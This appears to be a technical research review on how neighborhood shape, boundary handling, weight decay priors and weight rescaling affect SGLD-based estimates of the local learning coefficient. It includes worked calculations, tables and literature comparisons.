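A box with a small half-width h can extend far from w* when the number of weights d is large. Its corners are h√d from w*, and a point drawn uniformly from the box is typically about h√(d/3) away. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.26h. With a million weights and h = 0.01, the nearest wall is 0.01 away, a typical draw is 5.77 away, and a corner is 10 away.

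Points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball lie mostly just under its surface when d is large, because the share of the volume within q times the radius from the center is q^d. In a million dimensions, only about 0.005% of the volume lies more than 0.001% of the radius below the surface.

The ball with the same variance per weight as a given box has radius R = h√((d + 2)/3), or about 0.577h√d. The table compares the two with the matching Gaussian for a million weights.

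| Neighborhood | Setting | Spread per weight | Typical distance from w* | Largest change in one weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | h = 0.01 | 0.00577 | 5.77 | 0.01 |
| Ball | R = 5.77 | 0.00577 | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| Gaussian | γ = 30,000 | 0.00577 | 5.77 | no limit |

About half of the box's volume lies outside the ball with the same variance. Matching by volume instead gives a smaller radius, about 0.484h√d, and leaves nearly all of the box outside the ball. For an average loss, matching by variance is more useful because it makes the prior-dominated estimates agree.

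These distances also weaken the main argument for a hard wall, which is that it excludes distant optima. In the previous section, a second optimum lay at distance D = 2 from w* under a pull with γ = 100. With d = 10⁶ weights, the matching ball has radius R = 100, which easily contains the second optimum. Moving there leaves less of the radius for the flat directions. If most directions are flat, this multiplies the available volume by about exp(−dD²/(2R²)), which is exp(−200) here and equals the Gaussian penalty. As τ grows, a more degenerate optimum overcomes this penalty just as it does under the Gaussian.

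The ball must have a radius below 2 to exclude that optimum. The spread per weight is then at most 0.002, which corresponds to a γ of at least 250,000. At τ = 10,000, the prior would dominate in directions with curvature well below 25.

### Keeping the sampler inside

When an SGLD step would cross the boundary, the sampler can reject the step, reflect it back inside, or clip it to the nearest permitted point. Each step adds noise to each weight with standard deviation σ, the square root of the step size.

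Rejecting a step means staying at the current point and counting it again. In high dimensions, this fails if one weight crossing a wall causes the whole step to be rejected. In a box with σ = h/100 and a flat loss, each weight has about a 0.4% chance of crossing a wall. With a million weights, about 4,000 would cross at every step, so the chain would never move. Rejecting only the moves of the weights that would cross avoids this and, for a flat loss, preserves the uniform distribution exactly.

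When a step overshoots the wall, reflection places the sampler the same distance inside it. In a box, reflection folds each weight back separately and preserves the uniform distribution when the loss is flat. *Mirror Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the general rule for sampling, which is to reverse the component of the step that leads outward. *Constrained Dikin-Langevin diffusion for polyhedra* (2025) reports that reflective samplers are biased and inefficient near boundaries, and that testing for boundary crossings requires a lot of computation in high dimensions. The test adds little computation here, because a box needs two comparisons per weight and a ball needs one distance calculation.

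Clipping is the easiest rule to program, but it places every overshooting draw exactly on the wall. For a flat loss and σ = h/10, about 7% of each weight's draws end up on one of its two walls, where a uniform distribution has none. This makes the average of x² about 11% too high. A prior-dominated quadratic direction contributes to the LLC estimate in proportion to x², so its share is also about 11% too high. At σ = h/100 the error is about 1.2%. Clipping doesn't affect directions that the loss holds far from the walls.

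Clipped Langevin sampling approximates a continuous process that reflects at the wall, as *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* (2015) explains, so the bias disappears as the steps shrink, though slowly. In *Simplest random walk for approximating Robin boundary value problems and ergodic limits*, Leimkuhler, Sharma and Tretyakov (2020) prove that the error of their reflection method is proportional to the step size, and they cite an earlier clipping scheme whose error shrinks only with the square root of the step size. At those rates, cutting the error tenfold takes steps 10 times smaller with reflection and 100 times smaller with clipping. Their proof assumes a smooth boundary, which a ball has but a box lacks, though they note that their method can be used under weaker assumptions.

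Clipping does little harm in a high-dimensional ball because nearly all uniform draws lie close to the surface. When most directions are flat, noise raises the squared distance from w* by about dσ² per step, and clipping shrinks the displacement by a fraction of about dσ²/(2R²). A Gaussian pull shrinks it by a fraction γσ²/2. These fractions are equal when γ = d/R², which is the stiffness of the matching Gaussian, so a sampler that clips to a ball makes almost the same moves as one with a Gaussian pull.

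### Optima at the wall

The theory of the LLC requires the optimum to be in the interior of the neighborhood. A box centered on w* meets this requirement if w* is a minimum, but if w* lies on a slope, the lowest loss in the box is on its boundary.

*Sampling from Constrained Gibbs Measures* (Wang, Chen and Chewi, 2026) analyzes distributions of this kind, in which some coordinates of the optimum lie on the boundary and the loss rises steadily as they move inward. At inverse temperature n, the draws spread over a distance of order 1/√n in the interior coordinates but only about 1/n in the boundary coordinates, where their density is close to exponential. If the loss rises linearly in a boundary coordinate, the average excess loss from that coordinate times n is exactly 1. Such a boundary coordinate therefore contributes 1 to an estimate measured from the lowest loss in the region, twice as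 much as an ordinary quadratic direction.

As the minimum moves toward a wall and then past it, the contribution falls below ½ before rising toward 1. Suppose the loss is quadratic with a single wall nearby, and measure distance in units of the spread the draws would have without the wall. When the minimum is one unit inside the wall, the contribution is 0.36, because the wall removes high-loss draws on one side. When the minimum is exactly on the wall, the contribution is ½ again, because the remaining half of the quadratic has the same average loss as the whole. When the minimum is one unit beyond the wall, the contribution is 0.76, and it approaches 1 as the minimum moves farther away.

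An actual LLC estimate subtracts L(w*), not the lowest loss in the box. For a linear loss with slope g along one weight, it equals

1 − k coth k, with k = τgh

When k is large, this is close to 1 − k. The k is the drop in loss from w* to the wall, multiplied by τ, and the 1 comes from the exponential spread next to the wall. With g = 0.01, τ = 1,000 and h = 1.73, the box gives −16.3, while the Gaussian of equal variance gives −100. The wall limits the drop in loss only if the gradient lies along a single weight. If the same gradient is spread evenly over a million weights, each weight moves too little for the walls to matter, and the box also gives −100.

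Wang and colleagues show that Langevin sampling is fast once the chain starts near the optimum, if n is much larger than the product of the numbers of interior and boundary coordinates. They are concerned with problems that have few boundary coordinates, and their guarantee would not cover a large network with many weights at their bounds.

Boxes have also been used in training. *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics* (Leimkuhler, Vlaar and colleagues, 2021) limits the size of each weight, so its box is centered on zero instead of on w*. The method pairs each weight θ with an auxiliary variable ξ and keeps the pair on the circle θ² + ξ² = ρ², which guarantees |θ| ≤ ρ. On a small task of separating two spirals, a network trained with these limits and added noise reached 91.7% test accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary training.

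When the loss is flat, this construction samples uniformly along the circle, which makes θ more likely to fall near the limits of its permitted range. About 29% of the draws fall in the outer tenth of that range, compared with 10% for a uniform box, and the variance is ρ²/2 instead of ρ²/3. Two samplers with identical limits on every weight can therefore give prior-dominated estimates that differ by 50%.

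### Box sharpness

The best-known use of a box around trained weights is older than the LLC and looks for the worst loss in the box, not the average. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, wanted to know why networks trained on large batches of examples did worse on new data. They let each weight xᵢ move by up to ε(|xᵢ| + 1), searched for the highest loss f in that box, and defined sharpness as

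100 · (max f − f(x)) / (1 + f(x))

"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" (Keskar et al., 2017) compared six networks, each trained once with small batches of 256 examples and once with large batches of 10% of the training set. The large-batch solutions were sharper in every case, usually by one or two orders of magnitude. For a deep image classifier at ε = 0.001, sharpness was 8.7 with small batches and 925 with large ones. Test accuracy was 89.2% with small batches and 87.3% with large ones.

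The size of the box affected how much sharper the large-batch solution was than the small-batch one. For a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the large-batch solution was about 167 times as sharp at ε = 0.001 and about 70 times as sharp at ε = 0.0005. It was the sharper of the two at both box sizes in all six networks.

The highest loss in a box can be far larger than the average loss. If the loss is quadratic along one direction that spreads evenly over d weights, the highest loss is at a corner and equals ½μh²d, while the average over the box is μh²/6. The ratio is 3d, or three million for a million weights. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around large-batch solutions rose steeply only in a small subspace, around 5% of the whole, and was relatively flat in most other directions. Their search for the highest loss ran for only ten iterations, so the reported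 values are lower bounds on the true maximum. They repeated the search in random 100-dimensional subspaces and again found large-batch solutions sharper.

Later work cast doubt on both the measure and the explanation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make any minimum look sharp without changing what the network computes. The proof covers Keskar's box in the full weight space but not in random subspaces. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) used boxes with half-widths proportional to the size of each weight, which makes sharpness unaffected by rescalings that preserve what the network computes. Across 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In the paper's wider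 set of experiments, sharpness correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization.

The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work that traced the large-batch gap to too few weight updates and other work that trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. Keskar's experiments are still good evidence that batch size affected where those six networks ended up, but they do not show that sharpness in a box causes poor generalization.

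### LLC estimates inside a wall

No published study appears to estimate an LLC by sampling inside a hard box or ball, or to compare such an estimate directly with one from Gaussian localization. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, for example, define the LLC with a ball of radius r but use the Gaussian estimator of Lau and colleagues in their experiments.

Samplers suitable for hard boxes and balls already exist. *Sharp hypocoercive convergence estimates for underdamped Langevin dynamics with specular reflection* (2026) cites an analysis of clipped SGLD for smooth non-convex losses on convex regions, which include boxes and balls. The calculations above suggest that a high-dimensional ball would give nearly the same estimate as its matching Gaussian, and that a box would give a clearly different one only if steep directions lined up with individual weights. The deep linear networks for which Hitchcock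 and Hoogland computed individual coefficients would be a good test case.

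## Weight decay as a prior centered on zero

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. In a sampler, it acts as a Gaussian prior centered on zero instead of on the trained weights w*. This stops the weights from growing without limit, but it also moves the draws away from w*, which changes the estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC). If training also used weight decay, w* usually does not minimize the loss on the data, so the estimate can be negative. Numbers without a named source are hand calculations.

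### A spring attached to the origin

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. In the sampled distribution it becomes a second factor:

density ∝ exp( −τ L(w) − (p/2) ‖w‖² )

That factor is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/p per weight, and p is called the prior precision. The confinement terms in the SGLD update are

Gaussian pull: c(w) = −γ (w − w*)

Weight decay: c(w) = −p w

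Weight decay acts as a spring of stiffness p that pulls the weights toward the origin, and the localizing term acts as a spring of stiffness γ that pulls them toward w*. Together they are equivalent to a single spring of stiffness γ + p, centered between the origin and w* at γw*/(γ + p). If w* is the origin, the two springs have the same center, so the earlier results for the three-weight example also hold for weight decay.

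*Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (2021) includes the penalty in the sampler's updates but measures error on the data loss alone. LLC estimates usually treat the penalty the same way, though the paper is not about the LLC.

### The shift in one quadratic direction

Take one weight with excess loss ½μ(w − w*)², and let k = τμ be its stiffness in the sampled distribution. Multiplying the two Gaussians gives a Gaussian with precision k + p and mean kw*/(k + p). The draws are therefore centered at a distance p|w*|/(k + p) from the trained weight, on the side toward zero. The average of (w − w*)² is the variance plus the square of this shift, so

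LLC estimate = k / (2(k + p)) + (k/2) · (p w* / (k + p))²

A Gaussian pull of the same strength would give only the first term. The second term comes entirely from the shift and depends on the size of the trained weight. The correct value is 1/2 for any trained weight, but with k = 100 and p = 10, the estimate is about 0.56 for w* = 0.5 and about 2.11 for w* = 2.

| Strength (γ or p), with k = 100 | Gaussian pull | Prior, w* = 0.5 | Prior, w* = 2 |
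|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.558 | 2.107 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 3.375 | 50.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 10.38 | 165.3 |

A Gaussian pull that is too strong drives the estimate to zero, whereas an overly strong prior drives it toward kw*²/2, which is τ times the difference in loss from changing the weight from w* to zero. The estimate then measures how much the network depends on that weight, and it can be far larger than any coefficient a single weight could have.

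The two errors have opposite signs and cancel when w*² = 1/p + 1/k (|w*| ≈ 0.33 in the example). Over many directions of equal stiffness, the total is correct if the mean square of the trained weights equals 1/p + 1/k, even though most of the individual contributions are wrong, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the prior is harmless.

For a given p and w*, the shift contributes most in directions with k = p, where it adds pw*²/8. Its total contribution in a quadratic bowl is therefore at most p‖w*‖²/8. At fixed p, the contribution shrinks as τ grows, roughly as p²w*²/(2k), as expected from Lin's theorem on smooth weightings, since a Gaussian centered on zero is positive everywhere. For p = 10 and w* = 2, k must reach about 4,000 before the shift contributes less than 0.05.

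### Limiting size without staying nearby

An unused weight has k = 0, so its draws follow the prior exactly, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√p, regardless of its trained value. With p = 10, the draws have a standard deviation of about 0.3 whether the weight was trained to 2 or to 200. A Gaussian pull would keep the draws near the trained value.

This drift does not affect the estimate if the weight is unused everywhere, but many weights are unused only near w*. For example, a ReLU unit with input x between 0 and 1, an incoming weight fixed at 1, and a bias trained to −5 outputs zero for every input, and continues to do so as long as the bias stays below −1. Without the loss, a prior with p = 1 puts the bias above −1 with a probability of 84%, compared with about 0.003% for a Gaussian pull toward w* with γ = 1. A unit that was inactive in the trained network therefore often becomes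 active under the prior, and its outgoing weights then affect the loss.

Swapping two hidden units in w*, together with all their weights, gives a parameter setting that computes the same function and has the same norm, but may lie far from w*. A Gaussian pull toward w* penalizes this copy for its distance, while a prior centered on zero gives it the same density as w*.

Reaching one of the copies doesn't distort the measurement, because the copies have the same LLC as the original. The measurement is distorted if the chain reaches a more degenerate optimum with the same loss. The prior doesn't keep the chain away from such an optimum if its norm equals the original's, and favors it if its norm is smaller. Only the length of the chain and the barriers in the loss then keep the measurement local.

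### Trained weights that do not minimize the data loss

Suppose training minimized L(w) + (p₀/2)‖w‖². At the resulting weights, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the data loss, so the data loss still has a slope:

∇L(w*) = −p₀ w*

Cullen and colleagues encounter this slope in a proof about networks whose first layer is frozen. They remove it by letting the penalty go to zero, but it remains at a finite penalty. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) proves a related result for a model that learns the transition probabilities between states. With any positive weight decay, every global minimum of the penalized objective has a data loss above the lowest possible value, provided the transitions are more predictable than a uniform guess.

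For one quadratic direction, let q be the value that minimizes the data loss ½μ(w − q)². The penalized optimum is

w* = μq / (μ + p₀)

*On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) gives the same formula in matrix form. The sampler's draws are centered at τμq/(τμ + p). Unless q is zero, this equals w* only when

p = τ p₀

The penalty includes the factor τ because the sampler multiplies the data loss by τ, and scaling both terms equally keeps their ratio the same.

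For example, if μ = 0.1, p₀ = 0.01 and q = 2.2, then w* = 2. At τ = 1,000, the stiffness k is 100 and the matching precision is 10.

| Confinement | Center of the draws | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prior, p = 10 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| Training coefficient copied unchanged, p = 0.01 | 2.20 | −1.50 |
| Prior ten times too strong, p = 100 | 1.10 | 58.8 |
| Gaussian pull, γ = 10 | 2.18 | −1.53 |
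| Matched prior and pull, p = γ = 10 | 2.00 | 0.42 |

The estimates are negative because the loss is lower at 2.2 than at 2 and the draws gather near 2.2, not because of sampling error. A moderately strong Gaussian pull toward w* does not prevent this. Combining the pull with a matched prior does, because the pull, the prior and the loss then balance at w*.

Matching also has the drawback that, in a quadratic bowl, the matched estimate ½ Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + p₀) does not depend on τ. It is half the effective degrees of freedom of ridge regression, a soft count of the directions with curvature above p₀. In the example, it stays at 0.45 however large τ becomes. If p stays at 10 while τ rises to 10,000, the match is lost and the estimate falls to about −19.

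Negative estimates can also arise without a penalty, when an optimizer stops short of a minimum. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, the assumed noise level σ sets the inverse temperature on the squared-error loss to about 23 at σ = 1 and about 231,000 at σ = 0.01. The estimates were often negative at σ = 0.01 but settled near 9.5 at σ = 1. A nonzero slope in the loss at w* would produce this pattern.

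The gradient of the data loss at w* helps to identify the cause. It should be close to −p₀w* if the L2 penalty is responsible. A gradient that points elsewhere suggests unfinished training, which a matched prior will not correct.

### Decoupled weight decay

These formulas assume that training added the penalty to the loss. With ordinary gradient descent, shrinking the weights directly (decoupled weight decay) has the same effect. MosaicML's documentation page *Decoupled Weight Decay* notes that this equivalence holds only for certain optimizers and credits Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter with the decoupled method.

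The optimizer Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a number sᵢ based on the size of that weight's past gradients, so it matters whether weight decay is part of the loss or applied separately. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by sᵢ too. The decoupled version, AdamW, divides only the gradient of the data loss and leaves the decay undivided. When the data-loss step and the decay cancel, the slope of the data loss along weight i is approximately −p₀sᵢwᵢ*. The effective penalty on weight i is then p₀sᵢ, and a matched prior needs precision τp₀sᵢ for that weight. If sᵢ ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01, these precisions differ by up to a factor of 100.

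*A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) found that the differences largely disappeared late in training in its networks trained with AdamW. From step 30,000 on, the divisor was nearly equal to its small fixed minimum for most weights. A single precision would fit most of those weights, but it would be much smaller than τp₀.

Some networks have no penalized optimum to match. If scaling all the weights in a layer leaves the output unchanged, shrinking them lowers the penalty without changing the data loss, so the penalized loss has no minimum. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay* (2023) reviews work that treats weight decay in such networks mainly as a change in the effective learning rate. It also questions whether regularization is the main reason for using weight decay in training large language models. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating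 the Role of Weight Decay in Enhancing Nonconvex SGD*, note that there is little theory on why gradient descent with weight decay gives results consistent with the unpenalized model. A prior with p = τp₀ therefore describes training well in some cases and poorly in others.

### The data loss and the penalized loss have different coefficients

One way to handle the slope of L at w* is to replace L with the penalized loss in both the sampler and the average. The weights w* are then at a minimum, so the LLC is well defined, but it is the LLC of the penalized loss, not of L.

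An unused weight contributes 0 to the LLC of the data loss and 1/2 to the LLC of the penalized loss, because the penalty makes the loss quadratic in that weight. The 1/2 does not depend on the strength of the penalty.

In *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions*, Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023) prove a general result for networks with smooth activation functions (so not ReLU). If each weight has its own penalty coefficient, then for a generic choice of coefficients, the Hessian of the penalized loss is invertible at every point where its gradient is zero. Every minimum is then an ordinary quadratic bowl with an LLC of d/2, which depends only on the number of weights, d, and not on how the network uses them.

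Standard weight decay, with one coefficient for all weights, is harder to analyze. Bottman and colleagues show that it leaves some degeneracy in deep linear networks, where rotating a hidden layer changes neither the function nor the norm. They conjecture that it removes all degeneracy from nonlinear networks with enough data.

A network with two weights, u and v, and data loss ½(uv − 1)² shows the difference. The data loss is zero along the curve uv = 1, and its LLC there is 1/2. Adding a penalty of (p₀/2)(u² + v²) with p₀ below 1 leaves only two optima, at u = v = ±√(1 − p₀), and the penalized loss has an LLC of 1 at each. For p₀ = 0.01, a sampler with a matched prior and a large τ gives about 0.505 if it averages the data loss and about 1 if it averages the penalized loss, even though both chains visit the same weights.

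So to measure the redundancy in what the network computes, it is better to include the penalty in the sampler but leave it out of the average. The result is not strictly an LLC of the data loss at w*, because w* is not a minimum of that loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports stable estimates, given enough localization, for a similar case: checkpoints partway through training. It suggests that the procedure may be measuring the LLC of "a different potential", for which the current weights are a critical point. Once a network has finished training with an L2 penalty, the penalized loss is one such potential, but the data-loss average still does not estimate the penalized loss's LLC.

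### Matching the sampler to training

Cullen and colleagues recommend a weak, smooth prior that matches the weight decay used in training, so that the sampler does not distort the local geometry. The calculation above supports this advice and gives the exact condition for a match, p = τp₀.

Their appendix leaves out the factor when it first describes the prior. It adds a penalty of λ‖θ‖² to a loss averaged over n examples and describes this as a prior with precision 2λ. The distribution it then derives multiplies the whole penalized loss by n/T, where T is a temperature, so the prior's precision there is 2λn/T. For an LLC sampler, n/T corresponds to τ and 2λ to p₀, so the precision is again τp₀.

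They also suggest measuring at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against 1/log τ and extrapolating to infinite τ. This corrects for the logarithm in the volume law but not for a matched prior, because a matched prior has the same effect at every temperature in a quadratic bowl. If the prior is fixed, it matches at no more than one of the temperatures.

In their experiments, the choice hardly matters. The baseline weight decay was 0.00001 and τ was 30. If the decay is taken as p₀, a matched prior has a precision of 0.0003 and a standard deviation of about 58 per weight. The listed sampler settings include no separate prior, but include a Gaussian pull with γ = 5, which is about 17,000 times as stiff as the matched prior.

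The slope left by the penalty is just as weak. In a quadratic bowl, it can lower the estimate by at most τ²p₀²‖w*‖²/γ, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ times the squared norm. The network with 1,024 hidden units has about 163,000 weights, so their mean square would have to exceed 3 for the slope to lower the estimate by 0.01. Because the bound grows with the square of p₀, a decay 1,000 times as large could have an effect a million times as large.

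### Sampling the whole posterior

Other researchers want to find out which solutions the data and a prior centered on zero favor together, so the draws should be free to leave any particular w*.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, use such priors to study how a network learns to copy the previous item in a sequence. Their network has a single attention layer, which sets how much each position draws on every other position. They give all the weights zero-mean Gaussian priors and average over the weights to get a posterior over attention patterns. Because many weight settings can produce the same pattern, this posterior accounts for how much of weight space produces each pattern.

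Two numbers summarize the result, one measuring how evenly the layer attends to all positions and the other how strongly it attends to the previous one. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the most probable pattern jumps to copying at about 300 training sequences, where two separate peaks of the posterior are equally high. With linear attention, a simplified version, uniform attention appears first and copying then develops gradually. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the transitions by sampling and by ordinary training with Adam.

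A sampler kept near one trained network would not work for this study, because a chain confined to one peak could not show when the other becomes more probable. The variance of the prior is also part of the theory, because it determines how much evidence the data must supply before copying becomes more probable. But in an LLC measurement, the same variance is a setting that ideally should not affect the result.

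*A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* uses SGLD with weight decay as a training method. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, which removes patterns found in only one of two neighboring layers and preserves those found in both. The sampler's noise partly hides the result, because a learned pattern stands out only once it is stronger than the noise. The alignment between layers was partial and appeared only after step 20,000.

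### How training with weight decay affects measured complexity

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. Cullen and colleagues repeated their modular addition experiment with several values of weight decay and plotted the LLC estimate throughout training. They report that the estimate tracked the start of generalization in each setting, but they give no figures for how much weight decay raised or lowered the estimate.

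They also suggest that weight decay causes the late divergence between the LLC estimate and the trace of the Hessian by simplifying the network's internal representation and sharpening the directions that remain in use. Turning weight decay off after generalization would test this, but they do not report doing so.

Weight decay also changes curvature, though not always in the same direction. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) studies training at the edge of stability, where the largest curvature hovers around the highest value the step size allows. In convolutional networks, weight decay damped the oscillations in this curvature. In fully connected networks, it could lower the value around which the curvature settled. A prior-dominated LLC estimate depends on the sum of the curvatures, so a change in curvature could change the estimate even if the number of redundant directions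 stayed the same.

Networks trained with different amounts of weight decay can be compared using one fixed sampler or a prior matched to each network. With a fixed sampler, stronger decay leaves a steeper slope at w*, which can lower the estimate. With a matched prior, the slope no longer affects the estimate in a quadratic bowl, but as p₀ increases, a direction needs more curvature to count, which also lowers the estimate. Measuring every network both ways would show whether a difference between them depends on this choice.

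## How the units of the weights change the neighborhood

A Gaussian pull, a ball and a box with equal sides all treat a change of 0.1 in one weight as equivalent to the same change in any other. In a trained network, 0.1 may be a tenth of a typical weight in one layer and ten times a typical weight in the next. Two networks can also compute the same function with their layers' weights scaled differently, and a neighborhood of fixed size then contains different functions around each. The small examples below are hand calculations.

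### Rescaling two layers

A whole ReLU layer can be rescaled in the same way as a single unit. Multiplying its weights and biases by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it can move the weights a long way. If each of the two layers has a norm of 10, setting α = 4 moves the weights a distance of about 31, more than twice the two layers' joint norm of about 14.

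The smallest model with this symmetry has two weights and the loss

L = (uv − 1)²

This is twice the data loss from the weight decay example, so the LLC is again 1/2 everywhere along the valley uv = 1. The curvature across the valley is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32.1 at (4, 0.25). When the draws stay close to the optimum, the quadratic formula for a Gaussian of radius r gives these estimates:

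| τr² | At (1, 1) | At (4, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.498 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

At τr² = 0.1, the curvature threshold is 10, which lies between the two curvatures. Measuring at this setting would give the second network more than twice the complexity of the first, although both compute the same function.

The difference disappears in the limit because the LLC does not depend on the coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove this for any smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss. Near w*, such a change reweights volumes smoothly, so it alters the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. They add that the volume at any fixed tolerance can change. In the example, a small ball of radius R contains a low-loss area of about 2.8R√ε at (1, 1) and 1.0R√ε at (4, 0.25). A measurement at one temperature and one radius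 depends on both the constant and the exponent.

### The objection to flatness measures

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this symmetry to criticize the idea that flat minima generalize better. Rescaling by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α², so it can make any minimum with a nonzero Hessian look sharp.

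Measuring flatness by volume fails in the opposite way, by making every minimum equally flat. "Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets" proves that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected region around a minimum with loss below a given threshold always has infinite volume if neither weight layer is all zeros. In the two-weight example, the strip where the loss is below ε has area 2√ε · ln(b/a) between u = a and u = b, which grows without limit as the strip extends along the valley. A bounded neighborhood makes the volume finite, but its shape then determines how much of the strip is included.

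Rescaling leaves some volumes unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) measures the volume of the region that straight lines from a minimum can reach before the training loss passes a threshold, and gives an example in which rescaling does not change it. The calculation by Dinh and colleagues shows that rescaling two layers with n₁ and n₂ weights multiplies volumes by α^(n₁−n₂), so volumes stay the same when the layers have the same number of weights. If the layers differ by 1,000 weights, doubling one layer and halving the other changes the volume by a factor of 2^1000.

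### The rescaling test for LLC estimates

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested whether this objection applies to LLC estimates. They rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and estimated the LLC each time. The estimate stayed constant up to sampling error.

Ordinary SGLD could not have done this, because rescaling makes the loss very steep in one layer and very flat in the other, and only a prohibitively small step would be stable. Furman and Lau therefore added a preconditioner, a matrix A that gives each weight its own step size:

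w(t+1) = w(t) + (h/2) · A [ −τ g(w(t)) − γ (w(t) − w*) ] + √h · A^(1/2) η(t)

When the preconditioner A is constant and scales the noise as well as the forces, a sampler with a small step size h approaches the same target distribution for every A. The choice of A changes the sampler's path and how quickly it explores, but not the neighborhood. At (4, 0.25) with τr² = 0.1, every such sampler eventually gives 0.38.

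If A scales the forces but not the noise, the target changes too. A direction that the loss constrains tightly contributes 1/(2a) instead of 1/2, where a is its entry in A. The later account of the test by Lau and colleagues gives the update in this form. With that update, the estimates would have varied enormously across the sweep, but they stayed constant, which fits the earlier formula better. Both accounts also list the entries of A in the reverse of the order their stated rescaling requires, which is probably a notation error.

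Furman and Lau set A by hand from the known rescaling factor, which limits what the test shows because a matrix that matches the rescaling undoes it. The chain then has the same loss gradients and noise as before when translated back into the original weights. Only the pull differs, with stiffness γα² on the layer that was multiplied by α and γ/α² on the other. Without a pull, the same random numbers would produce the same losses at every step, so the results before and after rescaling would automatically agree.

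The test is therefore informative about finite radius only if γ was large enough to affect the result, and the description of the test doesn't give its value. If α ranged from 0.0001 to 10,000, the pull on one layer would have reached 100 million times γ. With γ = 1, the chain would then have been stable only at step sizes below about 0.00000004. The simplest explanation for the constant result is that the pull was very weak.

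A stronger pull can lower the LLC estimate, as a model with eleven weights shows. The model multiplies ten inputs by a vector w and the result by a single number v, and its loss is ½‖vw − t‖² for a target t of length 1. Ten directions change the function and the eleventh rescales v and w without changing it, so the LLC is 5. At τ = 10 million and r = 0.01, the estimate is 5.0 when v and the length of w are both 1. If w becomes 100 times longer and v 100 times smaller, the estimate falls to 0.91, because nine of the ten directions become much flatter and add less to it. A good preconditioner would help the sampler reach 0.91 sooner, but it would not bring the estimate back to 5.

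The test shows that a sampler that is given the rescaling can produce a constant estimate even when the rescaling would change a Hessian trace by many orders of magnitude. This answers the 2017 objection for the LLC itself, but not for an estimate at a fixed radius.

Deep linear networks would allow a stricter test, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between adjacent layers doesn't change the function. Hitchcock and Hoogland use such insertions to generate different settings with the same known LLC, and they control the size of the matrices to keep the settings numerically well behaved. Repeating the estimate with larger matrices and the same γ would measure how much it depends on the units of the weights.

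### Giving each layer its own units

A more direct remedy is to change the neighborhood. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) does this for Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, by expressing each tensor (a weight matrix or bias vector) in units of its root-mean-square (RMS) size. A displacement of 0.1 then means a tenth of a typical weight in that tensor. A round Gaussian in these units is equivalent to a pull with stiffness γ/s² in the original units, where s is the tensor's RMS size. This choice therefore changes the target distribution, not just the sampler's path.

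In the two-weight example, writing u and v as multiples a and b of their trained values removes the problem completely. The loss becomes (ab − 1)² around every optimum, so the estimate at τr² = 0.1 is 0.14 at both points.

Scaling one radius to the size of the whole network does not have this effect. Cai sets the radius for the digit classifiers relative to each checkpoint's norm, which adjusts for weights that all grow together but not for a shift between layers. The norm at (4, 0.25) is 2.8 times the norm at (1, 1), so a radius proportional to the norm raises the second estimate from 0.38 to 0.48 and widens the gap. Cai also notes that changing the radius at a fixed step size changes the strength of the pull per step, so a comparison across radii mixes the effect of scale with the sampler's discretization error.

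Scaling by tensor does not account for the fact that individual hidden units can also be rescaled without changing the network's function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that flatness measures others had proposed as scale-invariant are invariant only when the rescaling applies to whole layers. The quadratic networks of Cullen and colleagues have a similar symmetry for each of their K units, which removes one direction per unit and so accounts for the −1 in their formula K(3p − 1)/2.

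Two copies of the two-weight model can represent a layer with two units. The loss is (u₁v₁ − 1)² + (u₂v₂ − 1)², and the LLC is 1. The table compares estimates at τr² = 0.1 when all four weights are 1 and when only the first unit is rescaled, to u₁ = 4 and v₁ = 0.25.

| Units of the neighborhood | All weights equal to 1 | First unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| RMS size of each layer | 0.29 | 0.64 |
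| Size of each unit's own weights | 0.29 | 0.29 |

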